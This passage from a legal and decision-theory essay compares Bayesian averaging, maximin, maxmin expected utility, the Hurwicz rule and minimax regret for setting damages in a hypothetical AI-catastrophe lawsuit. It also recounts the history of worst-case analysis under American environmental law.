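With fat tails, Bayesian averaging can also be very cautious without any added aversion to ambiguity. Weisbach gives an example from the law professor Daniel Farber, who builds on earlier work by Weitzman. A policy will yield $100 million in 200 years, and the right discount rate, which converts future money into present value, may be 2% or 6%. The benefit is worth about $1.9 million today at 2% and less than $1,000 at 6%. The average is just under $1 million, almost all of it from the lower rate. Similarly, the log-uniform prior in the invented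 case gives only a quarter of its weight to probabilities above 1 in 10,000, but those probabilities account for about 90% of the $1.09 billion award.

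## The case for assuming the worst

Worst-case rules don't need the weights that a Bayesian jury requires and that the experts in the hypothetical case cannot supply. The decision-maker compares the worst possible outcome of each option and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the simplest application, the court would use the highest probability in the range, 1 in 1,000, and award $10 billion.

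### Maximin and maxmin expected utility

Under maximin, a decision-maker ignores probability and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose someone offers her a $1 ticket that pays $110 if a coin lands heads. Under maximin she refuses, because she could lose the dollar by buying the ticket and would lose nothing by refusing.

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a less drastic rule in 1989, maxmin expected utility. The decision-maker starts with all the probabilities that the evidence leaves open. She calculates the expected result of each option at every one of them, notes the lowest, and chooses the option whose lowest expected result is highest. If u(a, s) is the value of option a when outcome s occurs, and C is the set of probabilities she cannot rule out, the two rules are:

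maximin: choose the a with the highest value of min over s of u(a, s)

maxmin expected utility: choose the a with the highest value of min over p in C of E_p[u(a)]

E_p[u(a)] is the average value of option a when p is the true probability. If C contains a single probability, the second rule is ordinary expected-value reasoning. The second rule is the same as maximin if the evidence rules nothing out, so that even the worst outcome might be certain.

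Weisbach illustrates the second rule with a coin that may be weighted. All anyone knows is that the chance of heads lies between 40% and 60%. For $50, a player can buy either a bet that returns $110 on heads or one that returns $110 on tails.

| Choice | Expected result if heads has a 40% chance | Expected result if heads has a 60% chance | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | −$6 | +$16 | −$6 |
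| Bet on tails | +$16 | −$6 | −$6 |
| No bet | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Under the rule, the player turns down both bets. Weisbach points out that at least one of them must be good whatever the coin's bias, and that with a fair coin each is worth $5 on average. A person who keeps refusing such bets will lose money over time. Gilboa and Schmeidler accept this, and hold that it can be rational to take that loss to avoid very bad outcomes.

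The same rule gives a different answer if the player may place both bets on the same toss. She should then accept, because she pays $100 and is certain to receive $110. The heads bet does worst when heads has a 40% chance, and the tails bet does worst when heads has a 60% chance, so each bet covers the other's losses. The least favourable probability therefore depends on the option as well as on the coin, and the same will be true of the court's award.

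Weisbach also describes a version that the economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent took from engineering. Their decision-maker has a best guess about how the world works but suspects it is wrong. She gives other models less influence the further they lie from her best guess, and chooses the option that does best in the worst case that remains. This would suit a court whose experts agreed on a central estimate and disagreed only about how far to trust it, but the experts in the invented case have no central estimate.

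### When the worst case deserves all the attention

The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known defence of maximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing principles of justice for their society without knowing what position they would occupy in it, and argued that they should look to the worst position each set of principles allows. He did not recommend the rule for everyday use. Sunstein sets out the three conditions under which Rawls thought it reasonable:

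- The chooser cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or has very little confidence in them.
- The chooser cares little for anything she might gain beyond what maximin guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that she could hardly accept.

Rawls called maximin a rule of thumb for special circumstances, and thought the three conditions justified it best when they held together. When they do, the case for maximin is strong. A gambler who cannot calculate the odds, doesn't much want the prize and could lose everything has no good reason to play.

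The philosopher Stephen Gardiner applied Rawls's conditions to environmental policy in 2006. He began with a choice between option A, in which a person either receives $100 or is shot, and option B, in which she either receives $50 or is slapped on the wrist. If she knew that the chance of being shot was one in ten million, she might reasonably choose A. Without any idea of the probability, most people would choose B, because A's best outcome is only $50 better than B's and its worst is incomparably worse.

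Gardiner argued that climate change meets the same conditions. The climate system is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage might be catastrophic, and the cost of stabilising emissions, though large, would be manageable for the world economy. He therefore concluded that governments should take precautions against the worst case. As in *A Theory of Justice*, the missing probability matters much less when little is lost by caution and a great deal might be lost without it.

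Gardiner added that the threat must be credible. Without this requirement, anyone could block any project by describing a sufficiently terrible consequence. Sunstein points out that people who dismiss an outcome as unrealistic have already judged its probability. Gardiner's rule therefore requires at least enough information about likelihood to separate credible threats from fanciful ones. A court would have to draw the same line. Its award would equal $10 trillion times the highest credible probability, so an expert who persuaded the judge that 1 in 100 was credible would raise the award from $10 billion to $100 billion.

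*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that his principle matches people's intuitions about the standard environmental cases. It argues that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation together match those intuitions better, and that nobody can rank these practices from weak to strong. If that is right, Gardiner has described one of several sensible kinds of caution.

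Jon Elster made a similar argument about energy. In *Risk, uncertainty and nuclear power* (1979), he observed that the worst consequence of nuclear power is worse than that of fossil fuel, which counts against nuclear power under maximin. In later work, which Sunstein quotes, he held that people facing real uncertainty should act as if the worst possible outcome were certain, provided that the options have the same best consequences. This proviso serves the same purpose as Rawls's second condition. If two power stations would supply the same electricity, the public gives up nothing by choosing the one that cannot melt down.

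Elster's example has aged badly because it relied on his view that sun, wind and water were too doubtful to be more than "interesting side options". Sunstein quotes this view and asks what unstated probability judgment lay behind it. Another problem is that Elster and Gardiner used the same kind of reasoning but reached different conclusions about fossil fuel, because each had a different catastrophe in mind. Elster's argument supports choosing fossil fuel over nuclear power because of meltdowns, while Gardiner's supports burning less fossil fuel because of the climate.

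A more recent defence, *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), argues that risk-avoidance supports worst-case reasoning better than ambiguity aversion does. A risk-avoidant person gives extra weight to bad outcomes because of how bad they are, even when she knows their probabilities. The paper also shows how to adapt worst-case arguments so that the worst case receives more attention than other outcomes but not all of it. Applied to damages, this reasoning would justify charging a developer more than the expected loss even if every expert agreed on the probability, but it would not settle how much more.

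### Sunstein's four objections

Sunstein considers four objections to using maximin under Knightian uncertainty. He says he orders them from weakest to strongest, although he rejects the second and third outright.

The objection from triviality is that Rawls's conditions limit maximin to easy cases. If a society can remove an unknown danger of catastrophe for $1, it obviously should. Sunstein largely accepts this objection, because real disputes seldom involve such cheap precautions. A government that followed maximin on climate change would raise energy prices steeply, probably increasing unemployment and poverty. Eliminating every worst-case pandemic risk might require people to stay at home indefinitely. Defenders of maximin can either keep Rawls's second condition and accept that the rule rarely applies, or drop it and explain why people should give up things they value greatly.

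Economists who criticised Rawls, including Kenneth Arrow and John Harsanyi, objected that only someone infinitely averse to risk would follow maximin. Sunstein illustrates the point with two options. The first offers a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and welfare, and a terrible outcome otherwise. The second offers a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin favours the second because its worst outcome is slightly less bad, but that choice seems absurd.

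Sunstein replies that the example works only because it includes probabilities. Under Knightian uncertainty no probabilities can be assigned, so a person who avoids the terrible outcome is not ignoring a known low probability. He concedes that a version of the objection succeeds when the uncertainty is bounded. Even if people knew that the chance of disaster was between 0.02% and 0.05%, maximin would require them to base their decision only on avoiding that disaster.

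The invented case has bounded uncertainty, so this concession applies to it. Elster's advice to act as if the worst were certain would produce an award of $10 trillion, the full cost of the catastrophe, although every expert agrees that the probability was at most 1 in 1,000. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule uses the highest probability in the range, so it gives $10 billion. If the experts could show that the probability was at most 1 in a billion, it would give $10,000. A court that wants to assume the worst about an AI system should therefore use maxmin expected utility, because plain maximin ignores the undisputed limit on the probability.

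Sunstein's Labrador example is part of his answer to the third objection, Milton Friedman's claim that uncertainty does not exist. He also uses the example of a new song by an unknown singer. Its popularity depends on social influences that nobody can foresee, so a record company's bet on it reflects the company's hopes and is very weak evidence of the song's chances.

Sunstein thinks the strongest objection is that uncertainty is rare. He accepts that it is, at least in regulation, but replies that unusual cases do occur and that people are living with some of them now. For the award, the width of the range of estimates matters more than how often such ranges occur. If the estimates run from 1% to 5%, a court that used the highest would overcharge by a factor of five at most. In the invented case, it might overcharge by a factor of ten thousand.

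Sunstein accepts that following maximin can be reasonable. He asks regulators to consider how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by avoiding it. They can often answer both questions without knowing any probabilities. Suppose a new technology might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or cost a net $10 million, and nobody knows the odds. Under maximin, the government would ban the technology to avoid the $10 million loss, but Sunstein thinks it should not. He would favour a ban if the possible loss were a matter of life and death and the possible gain were small.

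His other example is a society with a limited budget that faces ten, twenty or a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability. It also faces as many lesser but still extremely bad hazards, some with a 90% chance of happening. Under maximin, it spends its money on the catastrophes first. It may have nothing left after the first one, and then suffer harms that were almost certain. A court faces a smaller version of this problem, because a developer can't use the money it spends on a remote catastrophe to prevent ordinary injuries.

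In an earlier article, *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) called the rule "a terrible idea" for regulatory policy in general. (The abstract in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* has the milder "not a good idea".) He listed four situations in which it might nonetheless be attractive: the worst cases are very bad and fairly likely, they are unlikely but so bad that their expected cost is still large, the probabilities are unknown, or the distribution has a fat tail. In the first two, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis may already favour removing the danger, so officials don't need maximin. The rule needs a justification of its own in the third, where officials don't know the probabilities.

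### Lost miracles

Worst-case reasoning can also overlook the benefits a dangerous technology might have brought. *Maximin* warns against regulating away "miracles", meaning extraordinarily large benefits whose probability is low or unknown, and treats them as a possible mirror image of worst cases. Sunstein takes the idea from the law professor Arden Rowell, whose *Regulating Best-Case Scenarios* (2020) calls such benefits "wonders" and contrasts them with catastrophes because they make people wealthier and healthier rather than poorer and sicker.

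Sunstein applies this to AI, writing that if governments eliminated its worst cases, people would also lose extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Rawls's second condition then fails, because nobody could claim to care little about a cure for a common cancer. Someone who never receives a cure is as badly off as someone who catches the disease in an accident, but the loss of a cure is much harder to see. No plaintiff can sue over that loss, so in a damages case it will probably come up only if the defendant raises it.

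Despite these doubts, Sunstein ends by supporting strong protective measures when the probability of a real catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. AI is one of his examples. He says that these measures would help people sleep better at night, and that if people take too many precautions, "so be it." This is more a judgment about temperament than a deduction from a rule, and he admits that decision theory cannot settle the hardest cases.

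### What the court would award

If the catastrophe is the only bad outcome that counts, the expected loss is highest at the upper limit of the probability range, 1 in 1,000. Under maxmin expected utility, the court therefore charges the developer one-thousandth of $10 trillion, or $10 billion. The court doesn't have to choose a prior, and anyone who accepts the same loss and upper limit will reach the same figure.

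But the court's award also affects developers of similar systems, who will expect to pay as much. Suppose another company is about to release a medical system with the same range of risk. The system would save 2,000 lives, worth $20 billion at $10 million a life, but would earn the company only $5 billion. Assume for simplicity that the company expects to pay the same award. It will withdraw the system if the award exceeds $5 billion.

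| Award | What the company does | Expected social result at 1 in 10 million | Expected social result at 1 in 1,000 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | Withdraws | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $4 billion | Releases | +$19.999 billion | +$10 billion | +$10 billion |

Even at the highest probability in the range, releasing the product does $20 billion of good and $10 billion of expected harm. A court that counted both would choose the $4 billion award under the same rule that had produced the $10 billion award. The rule still uses the highest probability to judge the risk of releasing the product, but withdrawing the product causes 2,000 deaths whatever that probability is. Once the court has to compare the two outcomes, the largest award is no longer automatically the safest.

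The result reverses if the product's benefits are small enough. If it would save only 600 lives, worth $6 billion, then at a probability of 1 in 1,000 society should expect a net loss of $4 billion, and the court should prefer the award that drives the product off the market. The decision therefore depends on the product's benefits, but under the strict liability that Weil proposes, the plaintiff can win without anyone proving those benefits, so the court may have to decide with little evidence of them.

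Plain maximin is less sensitive to such benefits. The worst outcome of releasing the product is a $10 trillion catastrophe, and the worst outcome of withdrawing it is the loss of 2,000 lives, so the court would still force it off the market. This changes only if the product might prevent a disaster of comparable size, such as a pandemic that would also cost $10 trillion. Both options then have about the same worst outcome, and maximin gives the court no reason to prefer either. Counting the good outcomes directly requires a different rule, such as the Hurwicz rule, which gives some weight to the best case.

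A court also has to decide whose worst case it is considering. For the developer, the worst case is a $10 billion bill when the true expected loss was $1 million. American courts take that possibility seriously enough to limit punitive damages under the Constitution. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule was meant for one person choosing among her own prospects, and it doesn't specify how to divide the losses from a mistake between a company and the public.

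### A legal experiment with worst cases

American environmental law once required federal agencies to study worst cases, though not to avoid them. The National Environmental Policy Act, signed in 1970, requires an agency to prepare an environmental impact statement before it undertakes or approves a major project that would significantly affect the environment. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body that oversaw the process, issued binding regulations, including one on missing information.

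An agency had to obtain information essential to its choice unless the cost was exorbitant. If essential information cost too much, or if important information could not be obtained by known methods, the agency had to weigh the need for the project against the risk and severity of the possible harm. If it went ahead, it had to include a worst-case analysis in the impact statement, with "an indication of the probability or improbability" of the worst case. The Council had added the probability requirement because commenters feared that agencies would overemphasize remote dangers. An agency could therefore have to indicate the probability of an event it lacked information about.

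The Fifth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to interpret the duty, in *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983). A port company and the operator of the city's wharves wanted to build an oil terminal in Galveston Bay, Texas, for supertankers of up to 320,000 tons, when tankers using the bay averaged 50,000 tons. The bay was a nursery for fish on which 98% of the state's commercial fishing industry depended. The Army Corps of Engineers, which had to approve the project, modelled the spread of an average spill for 24 hours and concluded that even a substantial spill would have only a minor effect on the bay as a whole. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, wanted the Corps to consider what would happen if a supertanker lost its entire cargo.

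The trial judge thought such an analysis would be guesswork, but the appeals court disagreed. Everyone accepted that a total loss could happen and that no model could predict where the oil would go after the first day. The regulation addressed this kind of gap, and analysts could still project further using what they knew about tides and currents. The court required these projections to be based on some information but did not hold them to the standard of accuracy that applied elsewhere in the statement. It also held that the Corps had to describe the disaster even if it was unlikely, although officials could consider how unlikely it was when deciding whether to issue the permits.

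The Fifth Circuit thought the regulation corrected a familiar abuse by agencies that had "cloaked themselves in ignorance". An agency that did not know how bad a spill could be had been able to say so and proceed. The regulation required it to tell the public what it might be risking. But the court left the Corps free to approve the terminal after doing the analysis, so the Corps could describe a total loss and then discount it as remote. A jury in a catastrophe case has no later chance to discount the worst case, because by putting it into Weil's formula the jury decides how much the developer must pay.

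It was unclear from the start which projects the regulation covered and how broad an analysis had to be, as McChesney (1983) noted in *CEQ's "Worst Case Analysis" Rule for EISs*. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, interpreted the duty broadly. *Save Our Ecosystems v. Clark* (1984) concerned federal plans to spray herbicides on forests in Oregon. Scientists disagreed about whether small doses could cause cancer, and the court required the government to analyse the possibility that they could. It was therefore uncertain whether the herbicides could cause the harm at all, whereas with an oil spill only the likelihood and extent of the harm were uncertain.

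In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court allowed an agency to assume something close to the best case. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would release no radiation into the environment. An appeals court found this assumption arbitrary, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed because the Commission had disclosed the uncertainty, used the assumption for a limited purpose, and offset it with cautious assumptions elsewhere. The Court added that judges should defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. The decision is compatible with *Sigler*, because both courts wanted agencies to be open about what they did not know, but it means that the Act never required agencies to decide as if the worst would happen.

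By then the Council wanted to narrow the duty, and in 1983 it proposed guidance that would apply the regulation only to impacts above a threshold of probability. Yost (1983), in *Don't Gut Worst Case Analysis*, answered that the duty was simple and already confined to rare but important circumstances, in which an agency wanted to do something that might have severe consequences and did not know what they would be. Others complained that a threshold would weaken the analysis of unlikely disasters. To apply a threshold, an agency must also be able to estimate the probability, which it may be unable to do. The Council withdrew the guidance in 1984.

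The Council then proposed to replace the regulation. Council on Environmental Quality (1985) expressed concern that the duty to analyze worst cases had led judges to push agencies beyond the "rule of reason", a doctrine under which an impact statement need not discuss remote and highly speculative consequences. Opponents replied that no court had demanded a worst-case analysis without scientific evidence to support it. The final rule, Council on Environmental Quality (1986), based the repeal on the Council's own view that the technique was flawed and could "breed endless hypothesis and speculation", and did not try to refute the opponents' claim.

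Under the new rule, an agency had to disclose that information was missing, explain why it mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence, and evaluate the likely impacts using methods that scientists generally accept. It still had to consider unlikely catastrophes if the analysis had credible scientific support, was not pure conjecture, and stayed within the rule of reason. The rule resembles Gardiner's later requirement that threats be credible. The Council expected agencies to include responsible minority views, so an agency could not cite only the scientists who agreed with it.

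Defenders of the worst-case analysis requirement told the Council on Environmental Quality that repealing it would weaken environmental protection. Some suspected that agencies found the analysis difficult mainly because they did not want to admit what their favoured projects might do. The Council answered that the new approach was "less sensational" and more professional, and that it would not let reluctant agencies avoid their obligations. It did not claim that worst-case analysis was impossible. It also dropped the requirement to state a probability, though it encouraged agencies to give one where the data were relatively reliable.

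The defenders had a point about incentives. An agency that must describe the worst case has a reason to investigate it, while one that must report only credible evidence may be better off if nobody gathers any. An AI developer is in a similar position, since it controls much of the testing that experts would use to estimate the top of the range. The Council's objection also has merit, because an analyst who has described the loss of one tanker can always add a second tanker, a storm and a failed clean-up. This doesn't happen in the invented case because the experts agree on an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 and a loss of $10 trillion. In a real lawsuit, the two sides would have to argue over both numbers, and a credible-evidence test would be one way to limit the dispute.

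The repeal did not immediately end the duty. Masterman (1989), in *Worst Case Analysis*, describes two later Ninth Circuit decisions that still ordered agencies to carry out worst-case analyses. The judges reasoned that the 1978 regulation had only written down a duty that earlier cases had already found in the Act itself, so the Council had no power to remove that duty. The Fifth Circuit had similarly called the regulation a codification of judge-made principles in *Sigler*.

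The Supreme Court rejected this reading in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a case about a proposed ski resort in a Washington State national forest and its uncertain effect on a herd of mule deer. A unanimous Court held that the Act did not require worst-case analysis and that the 1978 regulation had gone further than the earlier cases. It found that the Council on Environmental Quality had good reason to replace the regulation, since critics had argued that it distorted decisions by overemphasising highly speculative harms. The Court also stressed that the Act prescribes a process, not a result, so an informed agency may still make an unwise decision.

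The replacement rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), though the Council withdrew all its regulations under the Act in 2025. The argument for the older duty revived after the Macondo oil well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. Flatt (2012), in *The "Worst Case" May be the Best*, blamed the disaster partly on the government's exempting such wells from detailed environmental review and failing to consider how large a spill could be. He argued that the Act and the case law still require worst-case analysis where an agency might expect the harm. *Methow Valley* makes that hard to establish as a general duty, but his example supports the defenders' practical point, since officials approved the well without finding out how bad a spill could be, which they were never required to do.

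## The case for weighing best and worst cases or minimising regret

A court that charges the developer for the highest probability in the range ignores the possibility that the system was almost harmless. Two other rules take that possibility into account without requiring anyone to say how likely it is. Under the Hurwicz rule, a decision-maker judges each option by a weighted average of its worst and best cases. Under minimax regret, she works out how far each option could fall short of the best choice in hindsight, and picks the one whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. The rules can lead to different choices, but they give the same formula for a damages award if each dollar of error has a constant cost.

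### The Hurwicz rule

Leonid Hurwicz, a Polish-American economist who later shared a Nobel prize, proposed his rule in 1951 for people whose evidence is too sparse to support any probabilities. The decision-maker picks a weight α between 0 and 1 and gives each option a score:

H = α × (value of its worst outcome) + (1 − α) × (value of its best outcome)

She then chooses the option with the highest score. If α is 1, the rule is the same as maximin. If α is 0, she considers only the best outcomes, a rule called maximax.

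The philosopher Schwarz describes a deal that shows how the Hurwicz rule differs from maximin. You pay a penny if a bag contains a red tetrahedron inscribed with "R.H.S." in green ink, and otherwise you receive a million pounds. Under maximin you refuse, because you might lose the penny. Under the Hurwicz rule you accept unless α, the weight given to the worst case, is above about 0.99999999.

When the evidence limits the range of possible probabilities, economists apply the weights to the best and worst expected values instead of the best and worst outcomes. Weisbach calls this approach α-maxmin. In his weighted-coin example, the expected value of the bet on heads is between −$6 and +$16, so a player accepts it if her α, the weight she puts on the worst case, is below 8/11, or about 0.73.

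A court would need this second version. Suppose it applied the original rule to the invented case and put a weight of 1% on the $10 trillion catastrophe and 99% on no catastrophe. The award would be $100 billion, although the experts agree that the expected harm was at most $10 billion. Applied to expected harm, the same weight gives an award of $101 million:

0.01 × $10 billion + 0.99 × $1 million = $100.99 million

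The lowest probability in the range adds very little to this sum, so the award is roughly α times $10 billion. At α = 0.5, the award would be about $5 billion, and it would fall by only about $500,000 if the developer's experts showed that the lowest probability was 1 in 10 billion instead of 1 in 10 million. The developer could reduce the award far more by disputing the highest probability.

### Why only the extremes count

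Hurwicz and Kenneth Arrow argued that a person who knows nothing about the probabilities should disregard everything between the best and worst outcomes. Arrow and Hurwicz (2011), in *Appendix*, a paper first published in 1972, set out to characterise complete ignorance, in which the results of an action depend on an unknown state of the world. The blog post *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) gives a simplified version of the argument, with four conditions on a person's preferences:

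- If she likes x at least as much as y, and y at least as much as z, she likes x at least as much as z.
- If one option does at least as well as another in every state, she likes it at least as much. If it does better in every state, she prefers it.
- She cares which results an option can produce, and not which states produce them.
- If neither of two options distinguishes between two states, it makes no difference whether she counts them as two states or one.

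Suppose there are three states. One option pays $10 only in the first state, and another pays $10 only in the second or third. Neither option distinguishes the second state from the third, so the decision-maker may merge them. Each option then pays $10 in one of two states, and since she doesn't care which state that is, she must be indifferent between the options.

A third option might pay nothing in one state, $7 in another and $10 in the last. It is at least as good as an option that pays $10 in only one state, and no better than an option that pays $10 in two. She is indifferent between those two options, so she must be indifferent between all three, and the $7 makes no difference. By the same reasoning, any two options with the same best and worst outcomes are equally good, and an option is preferable to another if its best and worst outcomes are both better.

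The fourth condition is attractive because an award based on a uniform prior depends on whether the jury applies that prior to the probability of a catastrophe or to the number of releases per catastrophe. Under the Hurwicz rule, the highest and lowest expected harm are the same either way, so the award is the same.

A person who accepts the argument must sometimes be indifferent to an improvement. In the example, she must treat receiving $10 in two states as no better than receiving it in one, even if her payoffs in all other states are the same. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* points out that the four conditions contradict one another if she also prefers any option that is better in some state and worse in none. The argument also doesn't determine the value of α or establish that it should stay the same from one decision to the next.

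Considering only the best and worst cases could look perverse in court. Suppose nine experts put the probability of catastrophe at 1 in 10 million and one puts it at 1 in 1,000. If seven of the nine changed their minds and joined the tenth, the award would stay the same. That is reasonable only if the number of experts at each end is no evidence of which end is nearer the truth, perhaps because they all rely on the same untested assumption. If they worked independently, the court has some evidence about the probability and so is not completely ignorant.

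### Farber's α-precautionary principle

Daniel Farber, who teaches at Berkeley, adapted the Hurwicz rule for regulators. Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, calls his version the α-precautionary principle. The precautionary principle, in its usual forms, allows officials to act against a serious danger before they have scientific certainty. Farber's version also protects against losing the benefits of the best case. If H_W is the harm in the worst case and H_B the harm in the best, the cost of doing nothing is:

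αH_W + (1 − α)H_B

Officials have to answer three questions: what is the best outcome plausible enough to consider, what is the worst, and how optimistic or pessimistic should they be in balancing the two? Farber thinks politicians and the public can understand these questions, which would let elected or appointed officials make the value judgments openly instead of leaving them inside an expert's technical analysis. Deciding which outcomes are plausible still requires some judgment of probability.

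Farber's main example is climate change. If the worst case costs $1 trillion, the best case costs nothing and α is 0.5, society should be willing to spend $500 billion to avoid the risk. He then considers an optimist who sets α at 0.01 and expects warming to bring a $1 trillion benefit in the best case. If the worst case is the collapse of civilisation, which Farber values at $1,000 trillion, doing nothing still costs about $9 trillion. (Farber takes this value from an estimate of $10^16, which is $10,000 trillion, so the corrected cost is about $99 trillion.) He concludes that even optimists should support serious investment in reducing emissions.

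Farber reaches a milder conclusion about nanotechnology, which engineers materials at the scale of a billionth of a metre. It might bring new cancer treatments and universal access to clean water, but some nanomaterials damage the lungs of mice and the brains of fish. Because the potential benefits and harms are both large, he would let research continue, study the health risks, and, until more is known, restrict uses that might expose the public to these materials.

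The principle can also handle fat tails, where the expected loss may be infinite. Farber suggests cutting off the distribution at some plausible worst case and giving that case a heavy weight to make up for the worse outcomes left out. This avoids an infinite expected loss, but α then has to reflect both the official's attitude to uncertainty and the size of the losses she has ignored.

In *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a working paper for the Institute for Law & AI, Farber (2022) names runaway AI as a catastrophe whose likelihood is hard to quantify because nothing like it has happened before. He criticises the cost-benefit guidance that the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in 2003. The Office told agencies to describe alternative scenarios when they could not estimate probabilities, but gave them little help constructing the scenarios or using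 the results. Farber recommends α-maxmin as one of several tools and says that decision science has not produced a consensus. He doesn't propose a value of α for AI.

Another of Farber's tools is robust decision making, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed. Analysts run a computer model on hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, find the conditions under which a policy fails, redesign the policy, and repeat. The method suits a safety regulation that officials can redesign, but it is less useful to a jury, which can change only the size of the award. Farber also describes a variant of α-maxmin that adds a third term for the better-understood middle of the distribution. This variant would use the experts' agreement where they had any, but somebody would have to supply probabilities for the middle.

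Farber's proposed guidance, in Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty*, takes its basic wording from the 1986 rule that replaced worst-case analysis in American environmental law. Agencies could use α-maxmin to weigh any unlikely catastrophe that passed the rule's credible-evidence test. A court could likewise use the test to set the range and α to choose a figure within it.

The choice of α matters much less in Farber's climate example than in a damages award. He says a precise figure is probably irrelevant for climate, because the calculation already justifies more precaution than any political system is likely to deliver. Almost any α leads to the same advice. A court, however, has to order the developer to pay a specific sum, and in the invented case, moving α from 0.01 to 0.5 raises that sum from $101 million to $5 billion.

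### Regret

Farber and Weisbach both suggest that α-maxmin can be understood as a way of limiting regret. Decision theorists use the word regret for the gap between what a choice achieved and what the best choice would have achieved with full information. If u(a, s) is the value of option a in state s, its regret in that state is:

R(a, s) = (highest value of u available in state s) − u(a, s)

Under minimax regret, the decision-maker chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The lecture notes *Decision Criteria* credit the rule to Savage, whose axioms Bayesians rely on.

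Maxmin expected utility, which assumes the worst, would lead the court to drive the medical system off the market, even though the system would save 600 lives, worth $6 billion. Under minimax regret, the court must also consider what society would lose if the product were nearly harmless and nobody could use it.

| Choice | Regret at 1 in 10 million | Regret at 1 in 1,000 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
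| Release | $0 | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| Withdraw | $5.999 billion | $0 | $5.999 billion |

The court should prefer an award low enough to let the company release the product, because wrongly withdrawing it could cause a greater loss than wrongly releasing it. The comparison does not require a probability for either column.

### Deriving the award

The same reasoning can be used to set the size of a damages award. Let N be the true expected uninsurable harm, which lies between N_low and N_high, and let A be the award. Weil wants the developer to pay N. If A is too low, developers take too few precautions, and each missing dollar costs society u. If A is too high, they abandon useful products or spend too much on safety, and each excess dollar costs society o.

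The best award in hindsight is always N itself, so the regret is the cost of missing it. If the award is too low, the regret is largest when N is at the top of the range:

u × (N_high − A)

If the award is too high, the regret is largest when N is at the bottom:

o × (A − N_low)

Raising A reduces the first quantity and increases the second. The larger of the two is therefore as small as possible when they are equal, which gives:

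A = (u × N_high + o × N_low) / (u + o)

This is the Hurwicz award with α = u / (u + o), where α is the weight on the worst case, u is the cost of a dollar of under-deterrence, and o is the cost of a dollar of over-deterrence.

| Relative cost of under- and over-deterrence (u to o) | α | Award | Ratio to compensatory damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 0.9 | $9.0 billion | 450 to 1 |
| 1 to 1 | 0.5 | $5.0 billion | 250 to 1 |
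| 1 to 9 | 0.1 | $1.0 billion | 50 to 1 |
| 1 to 99 | 0.01 | $101 million | 5 to 1 |

The $5.0 billion award, which assumes that over-deterrence and under-deterrence do equal damage per dollar, can miss N by at most $5.0 billion in either direction. An award of $1 million or $10 billion could miss by twice as much. A court that wanted to stay within nine times the compensation, or $180 million, would need an α of about 0.018, which means believing that each dollar of over-deterrence does about 55 times as much damage as a dollar of under-deterrence.

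The derivation makes it possible to use evidence to choose α, but it assumes that every dollar of error does the same harm. The company with the medical system earns $5 billion from it and will withdraw it if the award is any higher. With equal weights, the exact award is $5.0005 billion, just enough to make the company withdraw the system, even though withdrawal carries the larger regret. The harm per dollar may also rise with the size of the error. If harm grows with the square of the error and a given over-charge does nine times as much harm as an equal under-charge, α is 0.25 instead of 0.1, and the award is $2.5 billion.

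Minimising maximum regret gives the same award as minimising the expected cost of error under a uniform prior, which treats every value of N in the range as equally likely. A Bayesian juror with that prior should raise the award until the probability that it is high enough equals u / (u + o), and this is exactly the minimax-regret award, whatever u and o are. The developer therefore pays the same amount as if the court believed the uniform prior, even though the court has avoided claiming that it is true.

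### Dollars or proportions

A court might instead care about how many times too high or too low the award could be. An award that is too low misses by a factor of at most N_high / A, and one that is too high by a factor of at most A / N_low. The larger of these factors is smallest when they are equal, so:

A = √(N_high × N_low) = √($10 billion × $1 million) = $100 million

This is the geometric midpoint again, and it can't be wrong by more than a factor of 100 in either direction, whereas the $5.0 billion award could be 5,000 times too high. Computer scientists use a related criterion, the competitive ratio. *An Axiomatic Treatment of Three Qualitative Decision Criteria* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2022) analyses it alongside maximin and minimax regret.

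Measuring errors in proportions instead of dollars divides the award by fifty. Proportions have some appeal on grounds of fairness to the defendant, since the Supreme Court also tests punitive damages by a ratio. Dollars suit Weil's purpose better. If the true expected harm is $10 billion, a developer that pays $100 million has no financial reason to prevent the other $9.9 billion. In proportional terms, that error is the same size as charging $100 million for a harm of $1 million, which overcharges the developer by only $99 million.

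### Options nobody chooses

Minimax regret has a formal defect that the Hurwicz rule avoids. Adding an option can change the choice between two others, even if nobody chooses the new one. Suppose option A yields 0 in one state and 10 in another, and option B yields 6 and 5 in the same states. Minimax regret selects B, because its largest regret is 5 and A's is 6. Adding option C, which yields −20 and 13, raises B's largest regret to 8 and leaves A's at 6, so the rule now selects A.

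| Option | Pays in state 1 | Pays in state 2 | Largest regret without C | Largest regret with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| C | −20 | 13 | n/a | 26 |

With only A and B available, the decision-maker chooses B, because its largest regret, 5, is smaller than A's. When C becomes available, the best result in state 2 rises from 10 to 13. B's regret in that state rises to 8, so she chooses A. She switches even though she never considers taking C and has learned nothing new about A or B.

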